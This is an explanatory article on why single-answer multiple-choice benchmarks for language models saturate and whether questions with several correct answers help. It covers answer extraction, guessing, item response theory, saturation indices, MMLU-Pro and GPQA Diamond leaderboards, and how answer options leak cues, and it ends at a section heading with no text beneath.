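# Why single-answer multiple-choice benchmarks saturate, and what questions with several correct answers measure instead

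## Multiple-choice questions and what their scores mean

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers, that researchers use to compare large language models (programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece). In most of these benchmarks, every question has exactly one correct answer. The best models now answer almost every question on the older benchmarks correctly, so their scores bunch together near the top, which researchers call saturation. Several research groups have responded by writing questions that can have more than one correct answer. Whether that is an improvement depends on the test's purpose, and the vocabulary for discussing it comes mostly from educational testing.

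### Inside a question

Testers call a question and its answer options an item. The answer key records which options count as correct, and a wrong option that looks plausible is a distractor. A typical item in *ARC*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) version of a test of 7,787 school science questions, asks which effect is most likely after a meteorite impact makes a planet rotate faster. The options are lower density, longer years, shorter days and stronger gravity, and the key is "shorter days". "Longer years" is a good distractor because it attracts anyone who confuses rotation with orbit, while probably very few people would choose "lower density".

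A model receives all of this as plain text, along with an instruction about how to reply. In its prompt, UK AISI tells the model to reply with only the word "ANSWER", a colon and one letter. The evaluator then has to turn the model's output into a choice.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so one way to find its answer is to look up the probability of each option and take the highest, as *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) does with its four-option questions. This avoids misreading a written reply. But testers often cannot see these probabilities for closed models, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses them only for models with downloadable weights. The method also breaks down for models that reason at length first, because the answer is no longer the next thing the model writes, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of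 Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*.

The tester can also let the model write a reply and then search the text for its answer. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a ten-option successor to the widely used MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) test, looks for the words "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. Some replies don't fit any such pattern, and *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) passes those to a second language model. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) passes every reply to a second model, tells it not to solve the question itself, and has separate codes for replies with no clear answer and replies with several conflicting answers.

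The method used to extract a model's answer from its reply can change its score. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested eight models of at most 8 billion parameters on a corrected version of MMLU. When the models reasoned freely before answering, their average accuracy was 57.6% using a pattern search to extract the answers and 60.3% using a model trained for that task, on the same replies. When the prompt imposed a fixed answer format, the two methods gave 57.7% and 58.0%. In one example, a model concluded that the most probable answer "may be C". The pattern search found no answer, the probability method gave A, and a human read C. Stronger models presumably follow format instructions better, but a difference of two or three points is as large as many gaps people quote between rival models.

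### Why the format became standard

Multiple-choice tests have been easy to score since long before computers could read. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914. The US Army tried it at scale in 1917, and machines later took over the scoring.

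Multiple-choice questions are attractive for testing language models for much the same reason. Once the tester has extracted the model's chosen letter, it can be compared with the correct one without any judgment. Free-text answers are harder to grade. The documentation for UK AISI's testing software gives the example of a question about which settings make a web cookie secure. Many wordings would be right, and text matching cannot reliably identify them, so a second model grades the answers. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses a pattern search to extract answers from four-option and ten-option tests, but has GPT-5.4 grade free-text medical replies against a rubric. Grading with a model costs money and introduces errors of its own.

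The share of multiple-choice tasks varies by source. Balepur and colleagues count 32% of the tasks in HELM (a Stanford evaluation suite) as multiple choice, 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found multiple choice in 40.0% of them, slightly less often than free-form answers. It also found that 81.3% scored answers by exact comparison with a key, while 17.1% used model judges and 13.0% used human ratings. Benchmarks in the research literature are therefore more varied in format than those on the headline leaderboards, but most also use answers that a simple program can check.

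### Accuracy, chance and ability

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's choice matches the key. If $\hat{c}_i$ is the choice on item $i$, $a_i$ the keyed answer and $N$ the number of items, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{c}_i = a_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Every item has the same weight, whether all models solve it or only one does.

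A respondent who picks answers at random has an expected score, called the chance floor, of 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Guessing also raises the scores of models that know some of the answers. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the items and guesses blindly among $m$ options on the rest, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/m$. A model that knows 60% of the answers will score about 70% on a four-option test and 64% on a ten-option one. Guessing also narrows the score gap between models. Between that model and one that knows 80%, the 20-point difference in knowledge becomes an expected score difference of 15 points with four options and 18 with ten.

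Real models don't guess at random. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess correctly half the time, and an attractive wrong option can lower a model's score below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Ability therefore has to be inferred from the observed score. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if these were synonymous with capabilities. Guessing is one reason they aren't. Another, Balepur and colleagues argue, is that recognising a good answer and producing one are separate skills, and models are often inconsistent between the two. They estimate that only about 7% of the requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked for evaluation or comparison, the kind of work that multiple choice resembles.

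### Five statements, asked about twice

Take five statements about water and put two different questions to them.

| Statement | Single-answer: "Which fact explains why a full glass bottle of water cracks in the freezer? Choose one." | Select all that apply: "Which of these statements are true? Mark every one." |
|---|---|---|
| A. Seawater freezes at a lower temperature than fresh water. | | correct |
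| B. Sound travels more slowly in water than in air. | | |
| C. Water expands when it freezes. | correct | correct |
| D. Fresh water is densest at 0 °C. | | |
| E. Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level. | | correct |

A respondent can answer the first question correctly just by recognising that C is true and fits the bottle. Their beliefs about sound or mountains don't affect the score. The second question is a select-all-that-apply question, one of several kinds of multi-answer question. The number of true statements isn't given, so a respondent who recognises C must still judge each of the other four. D is tricky because fresh water is densest at about 4 °C.

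The two questions in this comparison differ in more than format. Three of the statements are true, so "which one is true?" would have had no single answer, and the first question had to ask for something narrower. Converting an existing benchmark creates the same problem, because changing the number of correct options usually requires changing the question or the options as well. Single-answer questions remain the default in practice. UK AISI's software can handle several correct answers, but the user has to switch that setting on.

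### Difficulty, discrimination and validity

The second water question is surely harder than the first, but difficulty alone does not make it better, because "better" can mean at least two other things.

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of respondents who get it wrong. Discrimination is how well the item separates stronger respondents from weaker ones. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) explains that classical test theory measures discrimination as the correlation between scores on the item and scores on the whole test. Balepur and colleagues show why both measures are needed with an example of two items that are equally difficult because only one model solves each. The item solved only by the best model is working as intended, but something is probably wrong with the one solved only by the worst model.

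Item response theory, the standard statistical framework for exams, puts difficulty and discrimination into one formula. The chance that a model of ability $\theta$ answers an item correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $b$ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, and $a$ is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Take two models with abilities 0 and 1. On an item with $b = 0.5$ and $a = 2$ they succeed 27% and 73% of the time, so the item tells them apart well. Lower $a$ to 0.2 and the figures become roughly 48% and 52%. As *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) notes, an item like that gives little information whatever its difficulty. Now restore $a = 2$ but raise $b$ to 4. Both models fail more than 99% of the time, and a steep item has become useless for this pair because it is steep in the wrong place.

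A whole test can fail in the same way. Suppose three models take a test of 100 items on which guessing is impossible. All three solve the same 20 items and none of the other 80, so each scores 20%. The test is very hard, but it doesn't rank the models. Now suppose 30 of the unsolved items are replaced with ones that the first model always solves, the second solves half the time and the third never solves. The expected scores become 50%, 35% and 20%, so the test is easier and now ranks the models.

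The first version is worse with four options per item, because it then appears to work. Blind guessing on the 80 impossible items adds about 20 correct answers to each model's total, give or take four, so the three scores will usually differ by several points through chance alone.

In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) studied 513 multiple-choice items from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that its makers filtered to exclude those the models of the time could reliably answer. All 29 models were wrong on the same 85 items, which therefore lower every score without affecting the ranking. If the models were guessing independently among five options, they would all miss only about one item in 650, so presumably they chose the same wrong options or the answer key is wrong. Among the remaining items, engineering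 was the hardest subject and separated stronger models from weaker ones least well, while computer science was among the easiest and separated them best. The sample of models is small and the exact estimates varied between runs, although the order of the subjects stayed the same.

The same data also give one reason to use hard questions. Of the information in the engineering items, 69% concerned models of above-average ability, where the rest of the test was weak. Separating the strongest models requires items that are hard for them but that some of them can solve.

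Takayama and Shimizu found a similar mismatch in MMLU, using records from more than 6,500 models. High school mathematics had the lowest average discrimination of the 57 subjects, 0.16 compared with 1.93 for high school government and politics, and was also far more difficult. But most of those records are the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options, so the models couldn't work through the problems before answering. Mathematics might separate the same models better if they were able to do so.

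Validity is the remaining property, and the hardest to establish. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. A test can discriminate well between models and still lack validity. If half the models ignore the instruction to end with a letter and the pattern search marks them wrong, the scores will spread out, and will do so again on a second run, but they will measure whether models follow the format instruction. Only 53.4% of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

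### The claim about several correct answers

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi (2024), in *MMLU-Pro+*, argue that questions with several correct answers make a model evaluate each statement independently instead of anchoring on one, which allows "better discrimination between models". Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, likewise wanted their select-all-that-apply questions to be hard enough to differentiate models. The general claim is that questions mixing several correct options with plausible wrong ones separate the strongest models better than questions with a single correct option.

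Two models may both pick C in the first water question even though one knows all five facts and the other knows only that one. The select-all version can show the difference. But it also requires five judgements, and each could be affected by a careless slip or a disputed answer key, so the scores may contain more noise as well as more signal.

Lower scores are not evidence for the claim, since they show only that the test got harder. Wider gaps between models are better evidence, but they have to be judged against the sampling error, which is larger for scores near 50%. On a 1,000-item test, the standard error from the choice of items is about 0.95 percentage points for a model that scores 90% and about 1.6 for one that scores 50%. If a new format lowers two models' scores from around 90% to around 50%, the gap between them therefore has to grow by two-thirds to stay as large relative to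 its error. A convincing experiment would test the same models on the same subject matter in both formats, and show that the new format produces larger gaps relative to their error and ranks the models in the same order again on fresh items. Few benchmark papers report the statistics needed for this comparison. In Bean and colleagues' review, 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

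A difference in scores can be reliable without measuring the intended ability. In Xu and colleagues' results, Claude 3 Sonnet selected the complete set of correct answers on 36.5% of questions and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 32.2%. With about 1,600 questions, chance is unlikely to explain that difference. Yet the options the newer model selected were correct more often (87.6% against 84.6%). It scored lower because it selected too few options. Whether that counts as knowing less or being more cautious is a question of validity, which we can't answer from the ranking.

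## How a benchmark stops separating the best models

### Saturation, stagnation and human level

The case for a new answer format rests on the claim that the old tests no longer separate the best models. That can happen in more than one way, and the format may have little to do with it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. When the scores are indistinguishable but not near that limit, they call it stagnation. Models might all score around 40% because they lack the same skill or because the test is too noisy, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

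Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation, partly because good human baselines are often missing and partly because models can overtake people and still differ from one another. This happened with GPQA Diamond (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 198 four-option science questions on which experts with PhDs score 65%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard run by the model-testing company Vals AI, lists OpenAI's o1 at 73.2% and its later GPT 5.2 at 91.7%. Both models beat the experts, but their scores are 18.5 points apart, or about five standard errors.

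When scores on a valid benchmark cluster near the top, the models may simply have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues see this saturation as a problem only when the models still differ in ways that the benchmark no longer detects.

Saturation also depends on which models are being compared. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats saturation as specific to a group of models and a date, and rejects the use of any fixed score to mark its start. Scores on Vals AI's list go as low as 27%, and the same 198 questions separate the models in the lower half well.

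### From five scores to one number

To measure how tightly the top models are bunched, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a leaderboard, $s_1$ down to $s_5$. Each comes from a limited number of questions $n$ and so has a standard error, which they approximate as

$$\text{SE}(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \sqrt{n}.$$

The errors of the first and fifth scores combine into the error of the gap between them:

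$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

Dividing the gap by its error gives the normalised range $R$, and the saturation index $S$ follows from that:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

The index is 1 when all five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between the first and fifth grows relative to the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. At 0.7, the first and fifth models are about 0.6 standard errors apart.

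On MATH-500, for example, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the best recorded model scores 99.2% and the fifth-best scores 98.2%. With 500 problems, the standard error of this one-point gap is 3.4 points. The gap is therefore 0.30 standard errors, which gives an index of 0.92.

This standard error is unusual because it divides by $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$, which treats 500 questions as if they were about 22. Akhtar and colleagues do this because benchmark sizes run from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they don't want the largest to look unsaturated just because of their size. The choice makes a big difference to the result, so the last two columns below show the results for their five worked examples when every question is counted.

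| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Gap in ordinary standard errors | Index with ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly refreshed) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | below 0.001 |
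| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 | below 0.001 |

The order of the benchmarks stays the same, but LiveCodeBench goes from highly saturated to not saturated at all. Akhtar and colleagues found the same pattern in their own sensitivity check, where replacing $\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ barely changed the ranking of their 60 benchmarks (the correlation is 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

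The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead, which means the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table even though its top score is only about 79%.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, compared the saturation index with the best score across different kinds of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks and two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and QuAC, were also highly saturated, but their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this to ambiguity that no model can resolve from the question alone. Wrong answer keys or a scoring rule that rejects good answers would produce the same pattern.

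### What 60 benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues drew most of their 60 benchmarks from model developers' reports published between January 2022 and November 2025. A team of 23 researchers recorded the top five scores and 14 properties for each benchmark. By the published index, 29 of the 60 have high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high group. That share, nearly half, is a rough figure because of how the square root affects the index.

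Saturation is only somewhat more common among older benchmarks. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 42.9% among those released in the past two years to 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the average index rises from 0.51 to 0.60, but neither trend is statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues still describe age as a strong predictor because it has one of the two most consistent effects in a regression that considers the properties together.

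The other consistent predictor is size, and larger tests are less saturated. Some of this effect is built into the formula, because quadrupling the number of questions raises $R$ by 41% even if no score changes. Larger tests do measure differences more precisely, but the regression can't show that they resist saturation in any other way.

Expert-written benchmarks held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) both remained unsaturated after years of use. But the crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average, so age may explain some of the difference. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference to saturation, which surprised people who blame saturation on models having seen the questions. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks are private, far too few to conclude that privacy doesn't help.

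Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 closed-ended benchmarks, such as multiple choice and true-or-false, and 31 open-ended ones. They had expected closed-ended benchmarks to saturate sooner, because models can guess or recognise an answer they couldn't have produced, but benchmarks without answer options, such as MATH-500, saturate too. Comparing the two formats is one of the fairer comparisons in the study because the two groups are of similar age, and format had no reliable effect in the regression either.

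This result counts against the view that lists of options cause benchmarks to saturate. It is only indirect evidence about questions with several correct answers, because the researchers recorded whether a model picks an option or writes freely, not how many options are correct. The benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, so a modest effect of format could easily go unnoticed among 60 of them. Still, if removing the options doesn't visibly delay saturation, there is little reason to expect that changing only the number of correct options would.

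### A two-point lead on 198 questions

Suppose that two models score 93% and 95% on GPQA Diamond. Their ordinary standard errors are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{198}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{198}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}.$$

The error of the difference between the two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, about 2.4 points, which is larger than the two-point lead.

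Evaluators report standard errors close to these. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests, gives 2.0 points for Grok 4's 87% on GPQA Diamond and 2.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84.8%.

By the usual convention, a difference counts as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a two-point gap at this level, that requires

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2 (0.93 \times 0.07 + 0.95 \times 0.05) \approx 1{,}080$$

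questions, more than five times as many as the test has. Even then, a model with a true lead of two points would pass the threshold only about half the time, because its measured lead would often come out smaller. To detect the lead four times out of five takes about 2,200 questions.

This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. Both models answer the same 198 questions, and comparing them question by question can be more sensitive, but here it still can't reliably separate them. Scores of 93% and 95% are about 184 and 188 correct answers. In the most favourable case, the better model solves everything the other one solves plus four more questions. If the models were equally good and each disagreement were a coin toss, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

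Running each model many times averages out the variation between runs, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because the 198 questions are still the same small sample of what the test's makers could have asked.

### How much information an item carries

More questions are one remedy, and harder questions are another. Item response theory shows how much each is worth. When guessing is possible, its formula for a model's chance $P$ of success, with ability $\theta$, difficulty $b$ and discrimination $a$ as before, gains a chance floor $c$:

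$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

The information in an item measures how much one answer to it narrows down the estimate of the model's ability. With $Q = 1 - P$ for the chance of a wrong answer, it is

$$I = a^2 \cdot \frac{Q}{P} \cdot \left(\frac{P-c}{1-c}\right)^2.$$

The information from a test is the sum of the information from its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that sum. Without guessing, an item's information is $a^2PQ$, where $a$ is the item's discrimination, $P$ is the model's probability of answering correctly, and $Q$ is $1-P$. This is largest when the model has an even chance of success, so an item it is almost certain to answer correctly adds almost no information about its ability.

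Guessing reduces the information by an amount that depends on the model. In the table below, the first column gives a model's chance of solving an item without guessing, and the other columns give the information in units of $a^2$.

| Chance of solving the item unaided | No guessing ($c=0$) | Ten options ($c=0.1$) | Four options ($c=0.25$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.205 | 0.150 |
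| 96% | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.029 |

Guessing among four options removes more than three-quarters of the information an item gives about a weak model, because most of the model's correct answers are lucky guesses. When the item's difficulty matches the model's ability, guessing reduces the information by 40%, from $0.25a^2$ to $0.15a^2$.

For strong models, the effect of guessing on an item's information depends on whether we hold the success rate or the model's ability fixed. At a fixed success rate of 97%, the item carries $0.0285a^2$ with four options and $0.0291a^2$ without guessing, which is practically the same. At a fixed ability, a model that scores 97% with the help of guessing would score 96% without it, and the item would then carry $0.0384a^2$, about a third more. That gain is small compared with the fivefold loss from using an item that is too easy instead of one that matches the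 model's ability. The best models are therefore hard to separate because the items are too easy, since guessing mostly obscures differences among the weakest models.

If the two models that scored 93% and 95% on GPQA took a new test with equally discriminating questions pitched at their own level, their scores would be further apart. Without guessing, the same difference in ability would produce scores of about 45.5% and 54.5%, and telling the models apart would take about 240 questions instead of 1,080. With four-option guessing in both tests, it would take about 380 questions on the new one. Most of the saving comes from the difficulty of the questions, and the rest from eliminating lucky guesses.

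Studies of real benchmarks fit this account. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that items from HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, carried the most information when their difficulty was close to the model's ability. High discrimination hardly helped when an item's difficulty was far from that ability. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) counted the items that gave practically no information at each of five points along the range of ability, and found the most at the two ends. Part of this problem came from treating the estimated difficulties as exact, and allowing for their uncertainty largely removed it. A test can also be too hard for some models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), most of the proof tasks separated middling models very well and several separated the best, but none did much to separate considerably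 weaker ones.

All of this assumes that a single ability explains the results. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for how well each question suits each model, because two models with the same overall ability can succeed on different questions. Two models that both score 95% may fail on different kinds of questions, and their total scores won't show it.

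The arithmetic implies that if questions with several correct answers only make guessing harder, they will mainly help distinguish between weak models. To separate the strongest models, the questions have to be harder for those models while keeping discrimination high.

### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), who created MMLU-Pro, report that progress on the original MMLU stalled after GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. A year later, the leading models from four companies all scored 86–87%.

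Wang and colleagues first removed easy questions from MMLU. They ran eight open models with at most 13 billion parameters on it and dropped every question that more than four of them answered correctly, which eliminated 5,886 of 13,937. They then added problems from a science and engineering website and two existing collections of university-level questions. They used GPT-4-Turbo to write more wrong options, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. Finally, experts checked the answers and, with help from another model, looked for options marked wrong that were actually correct. The finished test has 12,032 questions, 83% of which have ten options.

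At launch, MMLU-Pro separated the leading models much better than MMLU did. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo scored 88.7% and 86.5% on MMLU, a gap of 2.2 points. On MMLU-Pro they scored 72.6% and 63.7%, a gap of 8.9 points. Because both tests have many questions, these gaps are roughly 6 and 15 standard errors.

Six standard errors would normally be enough to separate two models, but on MMLU the wording of the prompt caused more error than sampling did. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable wordings, a model's MMLU score typically varied by four to five points, more than the gap between the two models. On MMLU-Pro it varied by about two points. A benchmark with enough questions can therefore still rank models unreliably, because a large sample doesn't cancel out an error that affects every question.

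The lower chance floor explains little of the change. If GPT-4o picked at random whenever it couldn't work out an answer, its 88.7% with four options would mean that it answered about 85% of the questions correctly without guessing, and it would have scored about 86.4% with ten options. It scored 72.6%. The same calculation for GPT-4-Turbo predicts a gap of 2.6 points between the two models, but the observed gap was 8.9. The rest of the change must come from harder questions and from wrong options that mislead the models, and the comparison can't separate these two causes because Wang and colleagues changed both at once.

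### Where the tests stand in late 2026

MMLU-Pro saturated within about a year and a half. The three best results in Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* are 89.8%, 89.5% and 89.5%. Two come from Gemini 3 Pro Preview at different reasoning settings, and the other from Claude Opus 4.5. With about 12,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 0.4 points, too large to separate 89.8% from 89.5%. Separating them would take around 79,000 questions. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones are absent from the top of the list, presumably because Artificial Analysis has stopped running the test on them.

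Scores on GPQA Diamond started lower. The test includes only questions that the expert checkers answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts did. GPT-4 scored 38.8% when the test came out in November 2023. In the leaderboard data that Akhtar and colleagues collected, the top five models, all from 2025, scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. Their records list 564 questions for the test instead of 198. Correcting this raises the index from 0.80 to 0.88, which barely changes the conclusion.

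By September 1, 2026, the scores of the top five models on Vals AI's list had narrowed to between 93.9% and 95.5%, for an index of 0.97. The eleven best models are within 2.3 points, or four and a half questions, of each other. By the simple error formula, the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not significantly ahead of any of the next 23 models. Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tie at 93.43%, though Claude Fable 5.1 costs more than 13 times as much per word as Gemini 3.6 Flash. Price is a poor measure of ability, but a buyer can't tell from this test what the extra money buys.

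The order also changes with the evaluator. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3% on Artificial Analysis and 94.4% on Vals AI. The difference is less than two questions, but it would move the model from fourth place to second on Vals AI's list. The highest score on Artificial Analysis is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, which missed about seven questions. If the answer key is wrong on some of those, the remaining room for improvement is even smaller than 3.7 points.

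Vals AI has archived GPQA Diamond as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis lists GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro among the "Legacy Evaluations" in version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, a combined score for comparing models. That section also includes MATH-500 and the programming test LiveCodeBench, which aren't multiple choice. Some of the tests listed there have newer versions, so the label doesn't always mean saturation. Epoch AI still uses GPQA Diamond in its capabilities index, according to its *Included benchmarks*. That makes sense because the index covers 264 models going back to 2023, many of which score far below the ceiling.

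None of the nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis' current index uses multiple choice. They include tests of software changes, work in a computer terminal, research-level physics and open factual questions. One, which asks questions about long PDF documents, resembles the strictest multi-answer scoring because an answer must meet every criterion to pass. But the firm has responded to saturation mainly by changing the tasks, and hasn't tried multiple-choice questions with several correct options.

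## What a list with one correct option gives away

Many of a model's answers fall between knowledge and blind guessing, the only two cases the arithmetic has covered so far. Even when a model doesn't know the answer, the list of options and the promise that exactly one is right can be enough to narrow the choice, sometimes to a single option.

### Four routes to the right letter

A model that has never learned that water expands when it freezes can still use elimination to answer the earlier question about why a full glass bottle of water cracks in the freezer. It has learned that sound travels faster in water than in air, so it can rule out option B. It can also rule out the options about seawater and mountains, which have nothing to do with a bottle in a freezer. If fresh water were densest at 0 °C, as in option D, the water would shrink as it cooled and the glass wouldn't crack, so D is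 wrong too. Only C is left, and the model picks it without having learned that it is true.

A model may be able to find the correct option by comparing the options, without knowing the subject. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a question that asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. Nine of the ten options are amounts in joules per kelvin, and the tenth, the correct one, is 0 with no unit.

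A model can also work backwards from the options. To find which of 2, 3, 4 and 5 solves $x^3 - 4x = 15$, it can try each number in turn and stop at 3, without knowing how to solve a cubic equation.

Finally, the wording of the options can give away the answer. In another MMLU-Pro question, about what bacterial cells lack, the correct list of cell parts is much longer than the other nine.

These strategies are more useful when a model knows that exactly one option is correct. A model that eliminates every option but one has found the answer, and a model that works backwards from the options can stop at the first one that fits. A model that relies on cues in the wording only has to use them to rank the options, without establishing that any option is true.

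### What ruling out options is worth

The table shows how elimination raises scores on a four-option test if a model rules out the same number of wrong options on every item it can't answer directly, then guesses among the rest.

| Wrong options ruled out | Chance of success on those items | Score if the model knows 60% of the answers | Score if it knows 80% | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
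| None | 25% | 70% | 85% | 15 |
| One | 33% | 73% | 87% | 13 |
| Two | 50% | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| Three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Ruling out one option adds 8 percentage points to the chance of success, ruling out a second adds 17 and ruling out a third adds 50. Like blind guessing, elimination shrinks the gap between the two models, and the gap shrinks more when both are better at eliminating options. If the stronger model is also better at elimination, the gap can widen again, but part of it then reflects that skill.

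### Answering with the question hidden

Hiding the questions is one way to measure how much the options reveal. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 picked the right answer for 55.7% of the school science questions in ARC without seeing the questions.

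Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the list alone, then tested it on items outside its training set.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA, revised version | 50% | 83% |
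| GoldenSwag (choosing sensible continuations) | 25% | 93% |

MMLU-Pro's answer options gave away more than those of MMLU, the test it was meant to improve on. The trained model covered 19% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro. This is presumably because the wrong options that GPT-4-Turbo added differ in style from the right ones, which people wrote.

These figures show how much information the lists contain, not how much of it a model uses in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

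Deleting the items that one model can answer from the options alone doesn't protect a test against a better model. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 four-option questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. With the questions hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3%. It answered 1,419 items correctly in all eight option orders tried, where chance would produce fewer than one such item. Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku answered correctly in at least five of the eight orders. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4% but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, and further tests found no sign that GPT-5.6 had memorised the exam.

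In the same check on LEXam, another legal benchmark, accuracy was no better than chance. But LEXam's options are only pointers such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. Any telltale wording would be in those statements, and the check couldn't detect it because it hides them along with the question.

### The odd one out in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA was designed for free-form answers. Its creators wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of each other to help graders recognise different wordings. In the multiple-choice version, several wrong options therefore often made the same point, so a model could discard them together and pick the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a decision tree (a short series of simple rules) could score 79.6% with the question hidden. The wording also helps, since 25% of the true answers open with a negation,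 compared with 6% of the false ones, according to *judging by the cover*.

The creators responded with a version that has one right and one wrong option, similar in length and format where possible. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that models' scores on the two versions were highly correlated. Most models did significantly better on the new version and none did much worse, so the paper concludes that models had not made much use of the cue.

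The higher scores are weak evidence for this, since blind guessing scores 50% with two options and at most 20% with the original five or six. The correlation is better evidence, because a model that had relied on the cue more than others should have fallen behind them once the cue was gone. Both results are still consistent with all the models using the cue a little. Evans and colleagues still recommend the new version, because future models might exploit the old one. But the new version has cues of its own, as the 83% in the table shows.

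### Reasoning with the options in view

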